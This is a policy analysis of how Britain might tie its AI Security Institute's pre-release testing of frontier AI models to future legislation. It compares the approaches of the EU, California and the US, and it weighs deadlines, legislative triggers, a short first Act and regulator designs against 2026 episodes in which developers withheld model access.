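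This route has serious drawbacks. A company that faces a fine under the AI Act can see the Commission's file and respond to its preliminary findings. Developers and the public know much less about what CAISI's reviewers look for or what would lead to another export order. In November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The government can correct an executive decision quickly, as the 19-day restrictions on Anthropic show, but it can also make one quickly for bad reasons.

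British ministers would find this hard to copy. They control exports too, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's models leave from the United States.

| | Britain | EU | California | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to new models | Often before release, but unreliable | Three months late for Mythos 5; can now demand access | Published reports only | Before release, under a nominally voluntary framework |
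| Technical staff | More than 100 | About 40 in the safety unit, plus 60 outside advisers | No testing body | Less overall capacity than Britain, according to Brundage |
| Enforceable duties on developers | None specific to frontier models | Assess and reduce risks; answer questions | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | No standing duties, but export orders |
| Ease of correction | Ministers can change policy at once | About eight months for the Omnibus | New bills each year | Days or weeks, with little explanation |

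### Whether law creates capacity or fixes mistakes in place

Supporters of early legislation argue that a law creates expertise because it brings a budget, duties and information. They are right about information. The AI Office has questioned dozens of companies and opened channels for employees and business customers to report violations. In California, anybody, including AISI, can read what a developer promised.

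Their argument is weaker on staffing. AISI hired faster without a law than the AI Office did with one. A law can create posts, but it does not make Brussels salaries competitive. Still, a law need not slow recruitment, because a government could give its regulator the same freedom to hire that AISI has. Neither Britain nor the EU has yet tried this for frontier AI.

Opponents of early legislation reply that it locks in mistakes made in ignorance. The AI Act's research exemption and SB 53's definition of an incident are good examples, because both reflect a failure to imagine what testing might do to outsiders. But waiting probably would not have helped. AISI had more than two and a half years of experience before its own accident in July 2026, and it had not foreseen the problem either. A British law written with its advice in 2025 might well have had the same gap. When the accidents revealed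 the gap, California and the EU already had laws they could amend.

### The size of the market and the home of the firms

The European record cannot show how a British law would have fared, because the EU has more than six times Britain's population and is a much harder market for a developer to leave. As a hypothetical example, a developer might earn 20 per cent of its revenue in the EU and 4 per cent in Britain. A fine of 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover would then equal 15 per cent of its annual EU revenue, but 75 per cent of its annual British revenue. A developer that expected several such fines might leave Britain but stay in the EU.

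California has power over AI developers because most of the leading ones have their headquarters there, and the US federal government has power over them because it can restrict what they send abroad. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American owner. Parliament therefore has more influence over one leading developer than ministers usually suggest when they say that frontier AI is developed elsewhere, though Google could move sensitive work to the United States.

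The four governments also affect one another. The developers that gave AISI early access in 2026 were already subject to EU duties and were writing frameworks for California, so cooperating with AISI was less of an added burden than it would have been without those laws. Britain might therefore have gained less voluntary access if the EU and California had also waited to legislate.

It is also too early, after four months, to judge how the Commission will use its powers. By early December it had not fined a developer or ordered a model off the market. Christoph points out that the Commission's first cases against large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, including X, TikTok and Meta, also produced no fines in their first year.

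## Ways to tie early expertise to later legislation

Britain could keep learning before it regulates and still make it harder for ministers to put off a law indefinitely. At present, the voluntary arrangement continues if the government does nothing. Ministers or Parliament could change that by setting a date, agreeing in advance which events would force a decision, or passing a small law that later ones could extend. Several groups have also proposed a new regulator, which raises the question of whether AISI should become one.

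### Dates

The simplest way to tie early expertise to later legislation is to publish a date for a draft Bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* suggests that Britain may eventually need a regulator for frontier AI, and that Parliament could create it soon or in a separate Bill later. It asks the government to give a clear timeline for any later Bill in order to keep the public's trust and let developers plan.

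Setting a date for legislation guards against delay, which began in Britain long before AISI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that a committee of MPs decided in 2016 that AI needed further study before regulation. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, called the government's open-ended 2024 conditions for legislating "the policy version of Manyana".

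A minister's promise is easy to break, as the delays to Kyle's Bill showed. A deadline in an Act is stronger, because a court can order a minister to publish a report or draft regulations that the Act requires. But no court can make Parliament pass a Bill, and Parliament can abolish a duty it has created. In 2010 it set legal targets for reducing child poverty by 2020, and in 2016 it scrapped them. Ministers had to win a vote to do that, whereas the plan for an AI testing law lapsed in 2026 without a vote.

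A fixed date also weakens one reason for developers to cooperate. If a law will arrive in 2028 regardless, they cannot avoid it by cooperating.

### Triggers

The government can keep that incentive by committing in advance to legislate if a specified event, the trigger, happens. Suppose a law would cost a developer £50 million, and refusing AISI access would raise the chance of that law from 10 to 60 per cent. The developer would then spend up to £25 million to cooperate. But if every developer cooperates, the trigger never leads to a law. A government that wants a law eventually therefore also needs to set a date for one, and use the trigger only to bring that date forward.

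The 2024 conditions look like triggers for legislation, but only ministers can judge whether events have met them. Greg Clark's advice that year had the same weakness. Computer Weekly reported that he wanted the next government to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed, but someone would still have had to decide that those powers were lacking. A trigger is harder to ignore if outsiders can see the event and someone other than a minister declares that it has happened.

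A refusal of access is easy to define, but the government's secrecy about access would hide it. Before refusals could trigger legislation, AISI would have to publish a list of major launches and say whether it had received each model in time. The number of refusals required also matters. If, for example, there were 20 launches a year and AISI had a 5 per cent chance of missing each one for innocent reasons, such as a rushed schedule, a single-refusal trigger would have a 64 per cent chance of forcing a law within a year, even though the arrangement was working well. Requiring three refusals would reduce that chance to 8 per cent. If cooperation broke down and developers withheld 30 per cent of their models, the three-refusal trigger would still be met 96 per cent of the time.

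These figures count each refusal as a separate decision, but a single request from Washington apparently led to three refusals in September 2026. The drafters would have to specify whether such a group counts as one refusal or three.

The trigger could instead be a dangerous capability. If the government had adopted the four-hour hacking threshold in November 2025, Claude Mythos Preview would almost certainly have met it the following spring. This kind of trigger would apply even when developers cooperate. However, ministers who didn't want to legislate would have a reason to question AISI's methods or press its testers to delay. A second evaluator could reduce that pressure.

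Governments can ignore a trigger that only obliges them to consider a law. A 2019 Act dealt with this by setting the consequence in advance. It required ministers to make regulations allowing same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland if the region's government had not returned by 21 October. The government had not returned by then, and same-sex marriage became legal there in January 2020 without another Act. Parliament could legislate for access to AI models in the same way, but it would have to agree on the main rules before the trigger was met.

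### A short first Act

Parliament could begin with a law that covers only access to models and incident reporting. This would help keep the state from losing the information it is supposed to gather before regulating more fully. It would also avoid the hardest decisions, since a state can inspect a model without having decided how much danger to allow.

Even a short Act needs careful definitions. A developer might satisfy a duty to provide "access" by giving AISI the same chatbot the public uses. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the defence think tank RUSI, puts agreement on common terms and tiers of access first among its proposals. The Act could set a minimum tier and let AISI ask for more if it found something worrying in its first tests. It would also have to set security standards for AISI, because the state would be to blame for any leak from a compulsory test.

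Drafters of incident-reporting rules could look at a Bill that Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives on 25 June 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), it would make developers of certain highly capable models report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. A developer that found its model could help with a serious attack would therefore have to report this even if no one had been hurt.

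The Act would also need a penalty. After the Hugging Face break-in, Onwurah's September letter, published by the House of Commons, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering "additional statutory requirements". One such requirement would be a bar on selling a frontier model in Britain until AISI had tested it. If the Act required only that the test take place, a developer could sell a model that did badly. If the model also had to pass, Parliament would need to define a pass, which would require a longer Act.

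A sales bar could become an accidental ban if AISI fell behind. The Act could prevent this by letting a developer start selling after a fixed period, provided it had supplied the model on time. The bar would also have to cover free downloads, or developers of open-weight models could avoid it by charging nothing.

The main political risk is that ministers pass the short Act and then stop. A clause requiring them to publish proposals for the remaining problems within two years would make it harder to stop there.

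### Enabling powers, sunsets and reviews

The Tony Blair Institute mentions giving ministers interim powers until Parliament creates a regulator. With any enabling power, ministers may never use it, or may use it for things Parliament did not intend. An Act can largely prevent the first problem by saying that ministers "must", rather than "may", make regulations by a certain date, so that doing nothing would break the law. To address the second, the Act can limit the purposes of the regulations, require ministers to publish AISI's advice on them, and make the regulations lapse unless both Houses approve them.

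The government already plans a route from trials to permanent rules in another part of AI policy. According to a legal update by Mishcon de Reya, the Regulating for Growth Bill provides for an AI Growth Lab where companies can test new products and the state can test regulatory reforms under market conditions. Ministers could make successful reforms permanent through secondary legislation. Schemes like this usually relax existing rules during the trial, but ministers could create a similar route for safety, so that a worrying result from AISI led to a new duty.

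Sunset and review clauses guard against bad rules staying in force, which matters because early legislation does much less harm when Parliament readily corrects it. These clauses have had mixed results. Parliament had to renew control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects, every year from 2005, and did so until it replaced them in 2011. But most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 expired after two years. Renewal can become routine unless an independent reviewer reports beforehand on whether the law has worked.

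Parliament could also set an end date for the voluntary arrangement. An Act could give the state a power to demand access to models, which would take effect in, say, January 2028 unless both Houses voted to postpone it. Ministers who thought voluntary access was working would then have to persuade Parliament of that. An automatic start would avoid the weakness of section 40, the costs rule for newspapers, which ministers had to bring into effect and never did.

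### Statutory footing for AISI

Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, reports that speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September 2026 called for a statutory footing for AISI, licences for advanced AI, and safeguards in the cyber Bill. A statutory footing would put AISI's existence and duties into an Act, but would not necessarily give it any power over companies.

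The Climate Change Committee advises the government under the Climate Change Act 2008. It cannot give orders to companies, but by law it must report to Parliament on progress each year, and ministers must publish a reply by a set date. If AISI had the same duty to report, its November warning to Burnham would have gone to Parliament whether or not he wanted it published. An Act could also require AISI to list refusals of access, so that refusals could trigger legislation.

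An Act that established AISI in statute and required it to publish its findings would protect it from sudden reorganisation and from pressure to keep those findings private. It would not give AISI access to any more models, and AISI might lose access to some if developers disliked the publicity. Ministers could also present the Act as the promised AI law, since AISI is well known and few voters would notice that the Act put no duties on developers.

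### What the main proposals would do

*Guardrails for growth*, the November report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has the fullest list of what Britain lacks, with ten gaps and recommendations for each. The second column below gives an assessment of how far a short Act on access and incidents would close each gap.

| Gap the committee identified | Would a short first Act close it? |
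|---|---|
| No definition of harms or acceptable risk | No |
| No statutory power over model access | Yes |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Partly, because AISI could check some of them |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Partly, because accidents would become known |
| No evidence of safety required before release | No, because AISI would test but developers would not have to prove anything |
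| No mandatory incident reporting | Yes |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | No |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Partly, because AISI could test open-weight models first |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Partly, because victims would have better evidence |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No |

A short Act would therefore close two gaps and help with four. The committee wants much more, and thinks Britain may need five approaches together: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asks the government for a strategy that explains how existing and new laws would fit together.

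The duty to prevent harm is the most interesting of these options for a state that is still learning about AI, because it would make developers responsible for finding dangers that officials did not yet understand. British employers have had a similar duty since 1974. They must protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, without Parliament listing every hazard in advance. The weakness of this approach is that courts and regulators would decide what was reasonable mostly after something had gone wrong.

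The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent group that researches data and AI, called in a report of 13 July 2026 for a dedicated regulator to enforce the rules. The regulator could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute praises AISI's technical ability but argues that its work is disconnected from regulatory action. AISI can currently only report a flaw, while a regulator with power over release could make a developer fix it first or limit the model to certain customers.

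*From Turing to Tomorrow*, by three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. Where a detailed rule might require a developer to run a named test and stay below a certain score, a principle might require it to show that it has looked competently for severe risks and controlled them. The principle would still apply once models became too advanced for the test, but developers would know less about what the regulator would accept. Such a regulator needs staff who can recognise a poor safety argument, so this design would gain most from AISI's expertise.

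Other proposals are broader. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private Bill in 2023 to create an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators, find gaps between them and watch for risks to the whole system. His *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) cites Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89 per cent of the public supported an independent regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, chaired by Alex Sobel, who had proposed the shutdown powers in June, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for both developers and organisations that use AI.

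The deadline in Rijo's title does little to commit ministers to legislating. They must respond to a committee, but their response can be as vague as Narayan's September letter, which kept every option under consideration.

### One body or two

The campaign group ControlAI proposes making AISI the regulator, with authority to set and enforce safety standards. Experts who can test frontier models are scarce, so Britain might struggle to staff both AISI and a separate regulator. Officials who found a dangerous flaw could also act immediately, without first convincing colleagues elsewhere who had not seen the tests.

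The main argument against this is that developers might be less candid. A developer might tell a research institute about a near miss or a doubtful result, but consult its lawyers before telling a body that could fine it. In the mid-1970s, American pilots were similarly reluctant to report their own mistakes to the regulator that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power over them, took over collecting confidential reports.

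A single body that both tests models and enforces rules could get more flaws fixed than a separate tester, even if developers tell it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's model has ten serious flaws. The developer tells a separate tester about six, and the tester finds half of the other four, for a total of eight. The developer tells a combined body about only two, and that body finds half of the other eight, for a total of six. If the combined body can have all six fixed, it does better unless the developer would voluntarily fix at least six of the eight known to the separate tester.

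A separate regulator that could use AISI's results might do better than either. Parliament could require developers to give the regulator their models, safety documents and reports of serious incidents, and let the regulator ask AISI to run tests. AISI could keep reports of near misses and informal discussions confidential, except where lives were in danger. Developers would still worry that information might leak from AISI to the regulator, so the Act would have to define the exception narrowly.

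Private testing firms could supply some of the staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help to set requirements for domestic testing firms, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms. This would free AISI for harder work. But a firm that developers choose and pay has a reason to please them, and compulsory outside certification did little to reduce accidents in the chemical industry.

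British law cannot easily reach a model that its developer does not offer in Britain, so AISI will need some goodwill from developers even if Parliament gives the state strong powers. That is a good reason to give enforcement to another body. A country that could compel access to every important model would have less need for a separate enforcer.

### The September 2026 refusal under the Ada Lovelace plan

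On 1 September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. This would probably have broken no British rule even if Parliament had already created the regulator that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted and required developers to give AISI two weeks with each model before offering it in Britain. A wider law covering every frontier model from any company with British customers might have left Anthropic unable to obey both the British and American governments.

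The regulator would have made more difference on 22 September, when Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them. If the White House had still asked the companies to wait, they could not legally have offered these models in Britain that day. They would most likely have launched elsewhere and left British customers with older models. Washington reportedly dropped its request on 11 October. If AISI had received the models that day and taken its two weeks, they could have launched in Britain on 25 October, 33 days late. AISI would have tested the models before British customers could use them, and the regulator could have imposed conditions on their release.

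Opponents fear that developers would respond to such delays by leaving Britain. Suppose a developer earns £400 million a year there and loses a quarter of that revenue during a delay. A 33-day delay would cost it about £9 million, and six a year would cost about £54 million, far less than giving up the market. A developer that cared only about revenue would therefore stay but might regularly launch late, and much of the harm would fall on British businesses whose competitors abroad had better tools. The regulator could reduce that harm by allowing a limited early release to customers outside essential services.

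In *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, Dacombe (2026) prefers soft power, although she describes AISI's earlier access as "a system of patronage". The American reversal partly supports her. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) called it a big win for Britain, and it came without a British law. But Britain could not compel the change, and the models had by then been on the market for almost three weeks. A law might have brought the reversal sooner by giving American companies a reason to complain to the White House about lost sales. It might also have hardened the administration's position, and the events of September don't show which was more likely.

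The government could instead have set a trigger by promising to publish a testing Bill within 90 days of a third refusal of access in a year. If the three models launched on 22 September counted separately, the Bill would have been due by 21 December. Ministers would have been tempted to say that the problem had gone away once Washington changed its mind in October, so the promise would have had to state that restoring access did not cancel the deadline. Otherwise, a developer or the White House could stop a British Bill by handing over the models shortly before it was due.
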